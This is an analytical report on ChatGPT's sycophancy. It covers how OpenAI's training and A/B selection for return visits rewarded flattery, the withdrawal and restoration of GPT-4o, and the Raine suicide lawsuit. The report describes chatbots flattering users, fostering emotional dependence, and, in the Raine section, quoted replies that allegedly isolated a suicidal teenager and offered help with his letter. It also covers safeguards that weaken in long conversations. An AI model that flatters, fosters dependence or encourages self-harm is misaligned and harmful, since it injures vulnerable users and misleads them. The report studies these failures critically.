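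If the April update introduced the thumbs-based reward, OpenAI's explanation can account for why HH was more sycophantic than GG, but not why GG was already sycophantic. In March, company leaders had received a wave of strange emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. OpenAI has not published a comparable explanation of GG's behavior.

### How an A/B test can shape a model's behaviour

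OpenAI considered how often users came back when it chose among finished versions of the model. Hill and Valentino-DeVries don't report that it trained HH to bring users back. But choosing versions this way can act like further training, and the effect can build up over several updates.

Suppose a company makes five versions of a chatbot that differ by chance in how useful and how flattering they are, and that both qualities bring users back equally. If the company releases the version with the highest return rate, that version will on average be about 0.8 standard deviations above the typical one in both usefulness and flattery. (A standard deviation is roughly how far a version usually falls from the average.) If each new round starts from the last winner and its versions vary as much as the first five, flattery will have risen by about four standard deviations after five rounds, and managers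 who looked only at the return rate will have seen an improvement every time.

The effect would be weaker in practice because A/B results are noisy, candidates have to pass other tests first, and a company can measure flattery and reject the worst versions. Choosing one of five finished models also uses far less information than training on millions of ratings, and it can't produce a behaviour that none of the five has.

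In April 2025, training had probably made the candidate models more flattering before the A/B test. Training used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to reward replies that users liked at the time, and the A/B test then measured whether users liked the resulting model. The test was a poor check on the reward because both depended on the same kind of judgement. A test lasting several months might have shown people tiring of the praise, though some might have become more attached to the chatbot.

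The difference between training and selection affects where an investigator would find evidence of a company's motives. Chai built continued conversation into the labels for its reward model, so the evidence is in its training method. An investigator could read all of the training code for HH and miss the influence of retention, because people considered it only when they decided which version to release. A company could therefore truthfully say that it does not train its models for engagement, even if it selects them for it.

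### Evidence for each explanation

There is good evidence that OpenAI did not want a sycophantic model. Its Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy before the update, and the company withdrew HH within days of releasing it. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher who recalled the Replika dispute, told Fortune the day before the rollback that the model "so clearly has different goals than they want for it". HH was misaligned if judged by the Model Spec.

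The rollback is limited evidence of OpenAI's intentions, because the most vocal users hated the update and a company that cared only about popularity would also have withdrawn it. Removing flattery that users enjoyed would be stronger evidence. OpenAI came closer to doing that in August 2025, when it replaced GPT-4o with the less validating GPT-5.

The evidence for company incentives comes mainly from the launch decision. The team responsible for judging the chatbot's tone had warned OpenAI, but the company gave more weight to favourable usage figures. It also needed ChatGPT to grow to justify its valuation and attract billions of dollars from investors. No employee is reported to have said that managers wanted the chatbot to flatter users, and the people who approved HH may have believed it was better.

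OpenAI's spokeswoman, Hannah Wong, defended the use of such figures, saying that OpenAI tracks return visits as a sign that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". That inference is much less safe for a chatbot than for a calculator or a map, because people may come back for the praise, and the return rate can't distinguish that motive from usefulness. The testers' impressions were the best evidence OpenAI had for telling the two apart.

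How deliberate the release of HH was therefore depends on what the testers reported. If they said only that the tone felt wrong, as the postmortem suggests, the release resembles Cedar's case, because people at OpenAI knew that sycophancy was a risk and the company added a reward that encouraged it. If they told managers that HH was sycophantic, the company knew about the behaviour and released HH anyway. The Slack messages could settle this if they show who read them and when.

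The decision to keep GG is easier to classify. OpenAI's chief executive had called the recent versions too sycophantic, yet the company left one of them in place for hundreds of millions of people a day. It reportedly did so to protect technical ability. The decision shows that OpenAI would accept some sycophancy to keep other improvements, but it isn't evidence that the company wanted users to become attached. OpenAI tried to reduce the problem through the system prompt and trained GPT-5 to be less sycophantic.

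### What the postmortems leave out

The postmortems contain few numbers. OpenAI did not publish the weights of its reward signals, explain what the primary one measured, or estimate how much more often HH flattered users than GG did. It also gave no figures for the size, length or results of the A/B test. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the testers overlooked a large change or whether the flattery was hard to notice in short conversations.

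OpenAI also did not report an experiment that isolated the cause. It could have trained the same model without the thumbs-based reward and compared the two, much as xAI removed lines from Grok's prompt. OpenAI published the second postmortem only a week after the release, and its wording was suitably cautious. The New York Times was more definite. It reported that various teams examined what went into HH and found that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked, but it didn't describe how they tested this.

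OpenAI's postmortems also leave it unclear how new the thumbs data was. In the first, OpenAI described user ratings as a regular part of how it teaches models to apply the Model Spec. In the second, it described an "additional" reward signal introduced by the April update. Both statements could be true if OpenAI had previously used the ratings differently. If ratings had also shaped the March version, they might help explain why GG was sycophantic.

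In its postmortems, OpenAI wrote that "we decided to launch" but did not identify who made the decision or what evidence they had seen. It acknowledged that many people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, but did not report whether anyone was harmed during the roughly four days HH was in use.

### Sycophancy tests since the rollback

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let behavioural problems block a release even when A/B test results looked good. It also said it would weight long-term user satisfaction heavily in training. That should help with flattery that users soon find irritating, but it may not help with dependence, because a person who depends on a chatbot may be satisfied with it for years.

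GPT-5 was the first major test of these promises. OpenAI scored replies for sycophancy in conversations that resembled real use, and included the scores in the reward during training. In offline tests, where a lower score means less sycophancy, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, the standard GPT-5 model 0.052 and the slower reasoning version 0.040. In early A/B tests with real users, sycophantic replies were less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

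This is a substantial improvement, and the results from real conversations make it more convincing. But OpenAI did not say whether the grader used for testing was independent of the one used in training. If both graders missed the same kinds of flattery, the model could have learned to flatter in ways that neither detected. The comparison was also with the August 2025 version of GPT-4o, so it does not measure HH.

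In October 2025, OpenAI added tests for a related harm, emotional reliance, in which a model encourages unhealthy dependence on itself. It also said it had worked with more than 170 mental health experts to improve replies to people in distress.

Mental health and emotional reliance are more prominent than sycophancy in the company's 2026 reports. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), from July, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers ChatGPT's August update, have no section on sycophancy, but both give results for these two categories in long simulated conversations in which simulated users push the model towards bad replies. The scores show the share of the model's messages that followed OpenAI's policies. They can't be compared with the 2025 sycophancy scores, since a model can flatter someone's poetry without encouraging dependence.

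OpenAI also began to replay real conversations through new models before release. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how software removes the old model's last reply from a real conversation, has the new model write another, and grades it. This might have exposed HH's flattery if OpenAI had included a grader for it. But the method simulates only one reply at a time, so it would miss harm that builds up over many replies.

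*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) uses the method to track 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the reasoning versions of GPT-5 and its successors. Sycophancy is not among them, and the closest are emotional reliance and a mental health category, which covers replies that reinforce delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs. The table combines the paper's figures for actual use with scores from the July system card.

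| Model | Mental health test (higher is better) | Emotional reliance test (higher is better) | Emotional reliance violations per 100,000 replies in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.753 | 0.857 | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.975 | 0.953 | 12.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.985 | 0.985 | 32.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.820 | 0.915 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.991 | 0.953 | – |

GPT-5.4 had the best emotional reliance score in the table, yet in real use it broke the rule about two and a half times as often as GPT-5.2. The simulation had forecast 10.6 violations per 100,000 replies, slightly below GPT-5.2's rate. These figures are not strictly comparable, because the test used difficult invented conversations and the real ones may have changed as people used ChatGPT differently. GPT-5.4's rate in real use was also low, at about one reply in 3,100. Still, a good test score again failed to predict how a model would behave with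 its users. The scores for GPT-5.5 also show that improvements can be lost from one model to the next.

OpenAI's tests conflicted again in August 2026. The new version of GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.901 on self-harm in the simulated conversations, compared with 0.967 for the model it replaced, a statistically significant drop. OpenAI released it, saying that tests with real users had shown no increase in bad replies about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance. As in April 2025, the company gave more weight to results from users than to a warning. This time, though, it had counted harmful replies in those tests instead of relying on whether people liked the model, and it published the conflicting result on release day. It said it would keep monitoring the model and look into why the two kinds of test gave different results.

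## The return of GPT-4o and OpenAI's claim not to optimise for engagement

On 4 August, three months after the rollback, OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that its goal was not to hold people's attention, and that spending less time in ChatGPT was often a sign that the product had worked. It said it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether users left having done what they came for. But it also watched whether they returned "daily, weekly, or monthly", which it took as a sign that ChatGPT was useful.

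On the same day, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, announced that the product was on track for 700 million weekly users, up from 500 million at the end of March (Willison, 2025). That figure counts everyone who uses ChatGPT at least once a week, so it reflects return visits more than time spent. Three days later OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and many users found that the model they had been returning to use was no longer available.

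### Time spent, return visits, satisfaction and subscriptions

A company can stop pursuing one measure of engagement while still pursuing another, and dependence does not affect them all in the same way.

| Measure | What it counts | How dependence can affect it | What OpenAI said in August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent | Minutes or messages | Raises it if people stay for hours, but not if they visit often and briefly | Not how it judges success |
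| Return visits | People who come back within a day, a week or a month | Raises it | A sign of usefulness |
| Satisfaction | Ratings and survey answers | Either way, since people can love or resent something they can't do without | It wants to measure long-term usefulness as well as whether users liked an answer |
| Subscriptions | People who pay and keep paying | Raises it, because leaving is painful | Users whom ChatGPT helps will subscribe "for the long haul" |

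Suppose a company tests two versions of a chatbot on 1,000 people each. In both groups, 900 people use it for tasks such as finding recipes and writing emails, and 100 talk to it about their troubles. The second version answers faster. It also soothes the troubled users without helping them solve their problems, so they need soothing again the next evening.

| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
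| 900 errand users | 2 days a week, 10 minutes a day | 2 days a week, 8 minutes a day |
| 100 troubled users | 2 days a week, 30 minutes a day | 7 days a week, 8 minutes a day |
| Total time per week | 24,000 minutes | 20,000 minutes |
| Average number of users per day | 286 | 357 |

Time spent falls by 17%, while the number of daily users rises by 25%. The entire rise comes from the troubled users. A company that released the second version because of its return rate could truthfully say it did not want to hold anyone's attention.

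To notice the problem, the company would have to check which users are making the extra visits and whether those users' own difficulties are easing. OpenAI said in August that it was improving the way it measured long-term usefulness, but didn't explain how.

OpenAI also gave up little by making this statement. It did not yet sell advertising, so, like the companion apps that rely on subscriptions, it earned nothing extra from long conversations and could disregard time spent at almost no cost. It still needed users to return, because a subscriber who stopped coming back would soon cancel.

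### The study by OpenAI and MIT

OpenAI already had some evidence about its heaviest users. In March 2025, it and the MIT Media Lab published a study that combined data from ChatGPT with a month-long trial.

For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), Phang, Lampe and colleagues used software to look for emotional content in more than three million conversations. They also surveyed users through a pop-up and received 4,076 responses. Most people's conversations contained little emotion. A small group accounted for a disproportionate share of the affection, requests for support and pet names. Only a minority considered ChatGPT a friend, even among the heaviest users of its voice mode.

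In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a trial in which they asked 2,539 people to use ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. Of these, 981 finished. The researchers report that participants who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier at the end of the trial, socialised less with other people, and showed more emotional dependence on the chatbot and more compulsive use.

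These findings about heavy use are correlations, because participants chose how much time to spend beyond the minimum. People who socialised less at the start tended to use ChatGPT slightly more, so isolation may have led to heavy use as well as resulted from it. The association remained when the researchers adjusted for people's starting scores, but something else in their lives, such as a bereavement during the month, could still have caused both. The association was also fairly weak, with time spent accounting for about 5% of the variation in how much people's social lives changed.

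The researchers did randomly assign the mode of chatting and the type of conversation, so differences between those groups can be causal. Voice led people to spend more time with the chatbot. Those in the text group chatted for an average of 4.35 minutes a day, compared with 5.56 for those with a neutral voice and 6.16 for those with a voice that OpenAI had instructed to be more engaging.

The causal evidence on wellbeing is less clear. Among people who spent equal time chatting, those using either voice mode ended up a little less lonely and less dependent than those using text, though the advantage shrank with heavier use. But the mode affected how long people chatted, so comparing people with equal chatting time partly undoes the random assignment. More than 60% of recruits didn't finish, and the groups may have lost different kinds of people. Every group used a chatbot, so the study can't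 show whether using ChatGPT at all made anyone better or worse off.

The study supports OpenAI's decision not to treat time spent as success. It does not test return visits, the measure OpenAI kept, because everyone in the trial had instructions to come back every day. Phang and colleagues also warned that effects on a few heavy users may not show up in an average across the whole platform. The same could happen in an A/B test that compares average return rates.

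### GPT-4o's withdrawal and return

When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, it removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT without notice. Willison (2025) reported in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that old conversations reopened in the nearest GPT-5 equivalent. OpenAI apparently expected little trouble. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy during the launch demonstration.

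Users complained at once, and some said they had cancelled their subscriptions, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*. On 8 August Altman said on Reddit that GPT-4o would return for Plus subscribers and that OpenAI "will watch usage to determine how long to support it". By 12 August all paying users had it back. Windows Central's *It Makes Me Uneasy* pointed out that free users who missed the model would now have to pay $20 a month.

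Altman acknowledged that the sudden removal had been a mistake. Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Brings Back Legacy ChatGPT 4o Model in Response to Outcry* (2025) quotes a post in which he wrote that people's attachment to particular models felt "different and stronger" than attachment to earlier technology, and that OpenAI had been tracking it for about a year. Nine months earlier, the survey with MIT had also found that users were sensitive to changes in the chatbot's voice or personality. OpenAI therefore had reason to expect distress, even if the scale of the protest surprised it.

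The protest also makes the switch to the less validating GPT-5 weaker evidence that OpenAI would give up popularity for safety. Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism* reported Altman's statement that the company had "for sure underestimated" how much people valued some of GPT-4o's qualities. If OpenAI didn't expect the switch to make it less popular, the switch does little to show that it was willing to accept that loss. Once the loss became apparent, OpenAI promised within a day to bring GPT-4o back.

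### The case for keeping it

Many users argued that GPT-4o was better for their work. One told OpenAI that losing it without notice was a huge blow to a creative business. Others had used different models for different tasks and lost that setup overnight. This argument did not depend on attachment to the model, and OpenAI accepted it.

Others described a personal loss. *The GPT-4o Shock Emotional Attachment to AI Models* (Naito, 2025) collected 150 posts in Japanese and English from the first two days and found that people often called GPT-4o a trusted partner or an AI boyfriend. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts that used the hashtag #keep4o between 6 and 14 August. About 27% expressed attachment to the model, 13% described relying on it for work or similar purposes, and 6% did both. The posts came from only 381 accounts, all using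 a protest hashtag, so these percentages describe the protesters and not ChatGPT users in general.

The protesters also appealed to autonomy. One wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to", and called it a basic right. Lai's abstract describes the loss of choice as a catalyst that turned private grievances into a protest about rights. The study can't establish this because, as Lai acknowledges in the methods, it measured only which kinds of language occurred together. But the protesters' argument has some force, since they were mostly adults who had tried both models and preferred the older one, and OpenAI had overruled them without asking.

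Removing a source of support can also do harm. Willison cites Casey Fiesler, a professor who discussed the change on TikTok. Fiesler thought a chatbot should be careful about giving life advice, but that someone who already relies on it may suffer if they lose that help without warning. OpenAI could have addressed this concern by announcing an end date and keeping the model available until then.

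*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) is less sympathetic to the protest, which it interprets as a grief reaction and "not a rational assessment of capability loss". It also repeats one researcher's warning that a model optimised for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its withdrawal. This can happen even if the model has no wish to survive. If training on approval makes a chatbot easy to love, its developer may find it hard to withdraw, even for safety reasons. However, grief doesn't make a preference irrational. People can miss something because it was good for them, and a hashtag can't show how many of the protesters missed GPT-4o for that reason.

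### Acknowledged faults and informed adults

Four days before Altman promised to restore GPT-4o, OpenAI acknowledged in its August statement that the model sometimes "fell short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency", though it described such cases as rare. OpenAI had a replacement that handled them better, but it accepted GPT-4o's known faults and put the model back on sale.

A developer may learn that its model has acquired a tendency nobody wanted and keep selling the model anyway. Model misalignment would still be the original cause, but the company would have chosen to keep exposing users to it. An engineer trying to prevent another such model would study the training, but a court asking why a user encountered the behaviour in September 2025 would also have to examine the decision to restore GPT-4o.

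In November 2025, a member of OpenAI's technical staff who posts as roon called GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model" and said he hoped it would die soon, according to Wu. He later deleted the post. His opinion doesn't show what the managers who restored the model believed.

OpenAI could reply that informed adults had asked for GPT-4o. Altman said the company would generally follow the principle "treat adult users like adults", according to VentureBeat. Adults are allowed to drink, gamble and read horoscopes, and most people who wanted GPT-4o for fiction or company were probably in no danger from it. Many had used it for over a year and were familiar with how it behaved.

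The reply is much weaker for the people whom the faults affect most. A man whose chatbot has been confirming his delusion about his neighbours may know that it is warm and agreeable without knowing that it is wrong. Someone who has become dependent on it may be unable to weigh the alternatives calmly. Altman recognised part of this problem. TechRadar's *Sam Altman is ‘uneasy’ about the way people use ChatGPT* quotes him as saying that OpenAI did not want to encourage delusion in users who struggle to tell reality from fiction, and that treating people as adults would sometimes include pushing back on them. Restricting GPT-4o to subscribers did not screen out such users and may have concentrated them, since the most attached users had the strongest reason to pay.

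OpenAI did limit some of the risk. In late September Turley confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to GPT-5 or a reasoning model in the middle of a conversation about sensitive or emotional topics, whichever model the user had chosen. The switching did not change GPT-4o's disposition, but it reduced the number of vulnerable people exposed to it. It also shows that OpenAI had not simply accepted the model's faults to keep customers. The protesters objected to the switching too, because it removed GPT-4o from the conversations in which many of them most wanted it.

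OpenAI could have brought GPT-4o back out of respect for its customers' choices or for fear of losing their money. Its messages from 7 and 8 August would help to establish which, especially if they show whether anyone raised the model's effect on vulnerable users and how the company responded. Altman's stated criterion for keeping the model reflects less well on OpenAI, because he said usage would decide how long GPT-4o stayed, and usage would be high if people depended on it.

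### "Code Orange", friendlier personalities and advertising

In October Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, citing four employees with access to OpenAI's Slack, report that he wrote that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version of ChatGPT was not connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

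In the invented example above, the first version of the chatbot could reach that target if 20 of its 100 troubled users, who make up 2% of all users, began to come every day instead of twice a week. OpenAI could also meet the target with better search or new customers, and nothing in the published account suggests that it wanted dependent users. But the company had gone from paying attention to daily use to making it an explicit company-wide goal, and the head of ChatGPT had told staff that the safer model was falling short.

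The memo is some of the best evidence of commercial pressure on ChatGPT's design. But it came six months after the flattering update, so it can't explain how OpenAI trained that model.

Altman announced in mid-October that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could make ChatGPT friendlier again. Users would be able to choose its personality, and OpenAI would allow "erotica for verified adults" (quoted in Gizmodo). It is unclear from public accounts whether Turley's message prompted the announcement. Altman's claim about safety had some basis. Stanford psychiatrists who compared the two models found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, although it could miss harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. The MIT laboratory found it much improved in simulated crises but still weak at responding to people who felt addicted to chatbots.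 Extra warmth is most likely to cause problems for those people.

After GPT-5's release, OpenAI staff analysed a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.15% of users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, that would be about 1.2 million people.

By January 2026, OpenAI had released the friendlier personalities. It reported that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 let users choose styles such as "Friendly" and adjust the chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm. Because users choose the extra warmth, OpenAI's responsibility for it differs from its responsibility for flattery that nobody requested. In October Altman had presented adult content as coming soon, but at the end of January OpenAI was still "continuing to make progress" towards a version for adults. By then it had introduced software in most markets to estimate whether a user is under 18.

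Fortune (2025) reported that on 1 December Altman declared a "Code Red" to concentrate OpenAI's resources on improving ChatGPT, and postponed other projects, including advertising. OpenAI introduced advertisements on its Free and Go plans in early February 2026, according to ChatAI's *OpenAI Pulls GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and More in Major ChatGPT Model Shift* (2026).

Advertising gives OpenAI a financial reason to break its August promise not to judge success by time spent. Free users who came back used to cost the company money, though they might later subscribe. Now each visit is another chance to show an advertisement, and a longer conversation may offer several. OpenAI may still keep its promise, but an investigator would want to know whether the teams that choose between candidate models can see how much each would earn from advertising.

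### Retirement in February 2026

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, giving users about two weeks' notice. Altman had promised "plenty of notice". OpenAI (2026) said it had restored the model because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred its warmth. It added that its newer models now offered more personality and customisation, that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that retiring it would let the company concentrate on the models most people used. OpenAI did not mention delusion or dependency among its reasons.

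The 0.1% figure understates demand for GPT-4o among people who could choose it. Only paying subscribers could choose between models, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026). If the figure covers all users and, say, one in twenty of them paid, then 2% of paying users chose GPT-4o over the default on a given day. OpenAI did not publish the number of people, but 0.1% of 800 million users would be 800,000.

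Low usage was an odd reason to retire GPT-4o, though it would be a reasonable one for an ordinary product. The remaining users probably included many of the most attached, whom OpenAI had the most reason to treat with care, whether it kept the model or withdrew it. Wu collected 61,846 posts under #keep4o between August 2025 and March 2026, and found that users' reasons for keeping the model included the value they had found in it over time and doubts about whether its replacements were adequate, so OpenAI's improvements to GPT-5.2 had evidently not satisfied everyone.

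The retirement also makes it harder to find out what was wrong with GPT-4o. OpenAI kept some versions available to software developers, but on 17 February it withdrew the one that had tracked ChatGPT's updates. According to Wu, the most recent snapshot still available dates from November 2024, before the March and April 2025 updates that Altman called too sycophantic. Outside researchers now need OpenAI's cooperation or a court order to test those later versions.

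## The Raine case: changed rules or safeguards that weakened

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 26 August. Their suit is one of those that could lead a court to order access to the withdrawn versions of GPT-4o. They allege that OpenAI deliberately chose the design that harmed their son. OpenAI denies responsibility, but on the day they sued, it acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken in long conversations, which would suggest an unintended fault.

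### Adam Raine's conversations with ChatGPT

According to the *First Amended Complaint*, which the family's law firm, Edelson PC, filed in October 2025, Adam began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024 for help with geometry, chemistry and history. In late autumn he told it that he felt lonely, anxious and empty, and later he wrote about suicide. The family allege that from January 2025 ChatGPT gave him information about methods. By March he was spending an average of 3.7 hours a day on it.

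The lawyers quote disturbing replies from ChatGPT. When Adam said he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, it answered that his brother had "only met the version of you you let him see". When he wrote that he wanted to leave a sign so someone would find it and stop him, it urged him not to leave one. Five days before his death, it told him that he did not owe his parents his survival and offered to help him write them a letter. OpenAI objects that the family quoted selected excerpts, and The Decoder reported that the company gave the court the full transcripts under seal.

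The lawyers also count 377 messages that OpenAI's moderation software flagged for self-harm, and say the rate rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week in April. According to their summary of the amended complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), Adam had 300 chats a day in April and 17% of them contained self-harm language, which would be about 350 such chats a week. Either the software missed most of them or, as one passage of the complaint suggests, 300 was the figure for a single busy day. On his last night, the software gave a risk score of 0% to a photograph that showed he was in danger. The software was evidently unreliable, but if it recorded the other scores at the time, OpenAI had enough data to identify him as at risk.

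### The family's case that OpenAI chose the design

The original complaint focused on the launch of GPT-4o in May 2024. Los Angeles Times (2025) reported the allegation that Altman had moved the launch up to compete with Google, which "made proper safety testing impossible". The amended complaint also alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned evaluation into one week to launch a day before Google's event, and that Altman overruled staff who wanted more time.

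Hurried testing is a plausible reason for missing a fault. But the team that reportedly found its work "squeezed" assesses catastrophic risks, so even a longer review might not have included long conversations with a suicidal teenager. Adam died eleven months after the launch, when OpenAI had already updated the model and had time to run the missing tests, so the hurry in 2024 explains less about the replies he read in 2025.

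The evidence about how OpenAI tested GPT-4o is stronger. The lawyers infer from OpenAI's report on GPT-5 that the company had tested GPT-4o with single prompts, and that the model got a perfect score on requests for self-harm instructions. They write that it scored 73.5% in a later test that used several turns of conversation. The later test may also have used harder prompts, so the drop cannot be attributed to length alone. Still, the perfect score was a poor guide to how the model would behave in a conversation.

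The family also blame features that they allege OpenAI designed to make users dependent, including a memory that was on by default, human-sounding empathy, flattery and frequent invitations to continue. As evidence of the flattery, their lawyers quote OpenAI's first postmortem on sycophancy, but that postmortem was about HH, which OpenAI released 13 days after Adam died. In his last two weeks he was presumably using GG, the sycophantic version from late March. His earlier conversations were with older versions.

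The Decoder describes a leaked OpenAI strategy paper from January 2025 that counted "interactions with real people" among ChatGPT's competitors. Somebody at OpenAI evidently thought of friends and family as rivals for users' time. The reply about Adam's brother is what one might expect from a chatbot trained with that in mind, but it would take training records to show that the strategy influenced ChatGPT's training.

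### The rules on suicide, version by version

The amended complaint adds the allegation that OpenAI twice weakened its written rules on suicide. Ostrovsky (2025) reported in Time that the new allegation changed the family's theory from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct, which could raise the damages. OpenAI has published the rules, so anyone can compare them with the lawyers' description.

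| Version | On encouraging self-harm | On talking to a distressed user | The family's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines of July 2022 | Refuse requests for content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" it | Not covered in the passage the lawyers quote | ChatGPT had to refuse any discussion of suicide |
| Model Spec, 8 May 2024 | The assistant "must not encourage or enable self-harm" (a rule that users cannot override) | Listen, encourage the user to seek support, offer crisis resources, and do not "change or quit the conversation" (a default) | Keeping the user engaged became the primary directive |
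| Model Spec, 12 February 2025 | The same words, at the highest level of authority | Similar advice, now with "never change or quit", plus a warning against normalising harmful behaviour | OpenAI reduced the ban to an instruction to take care |

The 2022 guidelines, which Fortune (2023) described when OpenAI released them, are narrower than the family reads them to be. A boy who writes that he feels life is meaningless is not obviously requesting content that promotes or depicts self-harm, although a cautious reader might have refused him anyway. The guidelines were also instructions for the people who rated ChatGPT's replies. In *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023), OpenAI wrote that it was publishing only the portion of its guidelines on political and controversial topics, so it may have had other guidance on suicidal users.

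The May 2024 version ranked the ban on encouraging self-harm above engagement, not below it as the lawyers argue (OpenAI, 2024). It lists the ban as a rule, while the instruction to stay in the conversation is a default that refers back to the ban. OpenAI called the document a first draft that it had not yet used in its current form. GPT-4o came out five days later, so the draft cannot have shaped its original training, although parts of the text came from older guidance that OpenAI had used.

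The lawyers' summary is least accurate in its claim that OpenAI "downgraded" the ban in February 2025. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) of 12 February has a section headed "Do not encourage self-harm", which users and operators cannot override. Its example of a correct reply to someone who asks about methods is a refusal with a crisis line. The complaint itself concedes that the ban was still there. OpenAI moved the ban from a section on information hazards to one on risky situations, and left self-harm out of a new list of disallowed content. These changes may have signalled a shift in priorities, but they did not permit what ChatGPT allegedly told Adam.

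The lawyers are right that both versions of the Model Spec told the model to stay in the conversation. In its examples, OpenAI counts it as a violation if the assistant tells a suicidal user that it is uncomfortable with the subject and proposes another. This suggests a reason for the rule, since a person who has just confided in someone may take that response as rejection. But "never" is a strict instruction, and a chatbot can refer a user to a person without changing the subject abruptly. In September 2025 a group of clinicians recommended that ChatGPT respond to any suicidal message by stating that it is not human and cannot give the support the user needs, then directing them to people who can.

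The lawyers also argue that ChatGPT's replies followed the February rules exactly, because they acknowledged Adam's feelings, reassured him and kept him talking. The replies did do this, but they broke other parts of the rules. Telling a suicidal boy that he owes nobody his survival normalises harm, and offering to help with his letter arguably enables it, so the replies were misaligned by OpenAI's own written rules. The rules may still have contributed to them. If raters rewarded warmth in thousands of ordinary conversations and seldom saw one in which warmth was dangerous, the model could have learned to sympathise with whatever a user said.

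According to the lawyers' summary, the share of Adam's chats with self-harm language rose from 1.6% in January, before the February change, to 17% in April. But his use had been growing since December, and his condition may have worsened for other reasons. OpenAI also wrote in the February version that its models did not yet fully reflect the document, so ChatGPT may not have changed when the document was published.

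In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI gave customisation, transparency and freedom to explore ideas as its reasons for the February version. The next relevant change tightened the rules. The version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) dated 27 October, five days after the amended complaint, includes the rule on respecting real-world ties, which the reply about Adam's brother would have broken.

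### OpenAI's answer in court

OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November 2025. According to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025), the company told the court that ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. It also said that he had told ChatGPT he repeatedly reached out to people in his life, and argued that he had misused the product and had been at risk before he used it. The same day, OpenAI promised in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) to make its case with care and respect.

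The referrals are good evidence that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to send people for help, which a company that wanted only to keep Adam talking would have had little reason to do. In the complaint, the lawyers count 1,275 mentions of suicide by ChatGPT, six times as many as by Adam, but some of those were probably in messages about suicide hotlines. However, the total of 100 referrals does not show whether ChatGPT made one after every dangerous message or made ninety in the winter and ten in the last fortnight.

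The complaint supports the claim that Adam was already at risk, since it quotes him telling ChatGPT that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. His history is relevant to what caused his death, which a jury may have to decide. But it does not explain ChatGPT's replies, and the safeguards are meant for people with such a history.

The argument about misuse is weaker. American courts often ask whether a company could have foreseen the misuse, and OpenAI plainly expected such conversations, because its Model Spec includes an example of how ChatGPT should respond to a user who says he might kill himself.

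### How safeguards can weaken in a long conversation

In its post of 26 August 2025, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards were more reliable in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" in long ones. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but after many messages it might give an answer that violates the safeguards.

The model's weights do not change during a conversation, but the text it responds to keeps growing. OpenAI's post did not explain why the safeguards weaken, and several mechanisms are plausible.

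The growing text includes the model's own replies. If those replies have sounded for weeks like an intimate friend who never judges, the most natural next reply is in the same voice, and a formal referral to a hotline seems out of character. Lu and colleagues saw an open model drift in this way with a simulated user in distress.

If training covered mostly short conversations, the model may have learned to respond safely to a first mention of suicide but not to one after hundreds of messages. If the model could still recognise the danger, this would be goal misgeneralisation, as with the shield-collecting agents.

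The software around the model can also contribute to harm. OpenAI noted in the February 2025 Model Spec that some ChatGPT conversations grow too long for the model to process, so the software cuts them, keeping the newest and most relevant parts. This could remove an early message disclosing a suicide attempt while keeping recent affectionate ones. That would be a fault in the product rather than a disposition of the model.

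Long use is risky even if safeguards don't weaken. Suppose a model responds safely to 99.5% of messages about suicide, however long the conversation. The chance of at least one unsafe reply in 300 messages is 1 − 0.995³⁰⁰, or about 78%, and the expected number of unsafe replies is 1.5. If a second model's failure rate rises from 0.5% to 5% halfway through, the expected number is about eight. A test that uses only single messages would give both models the same score of 99.5%.

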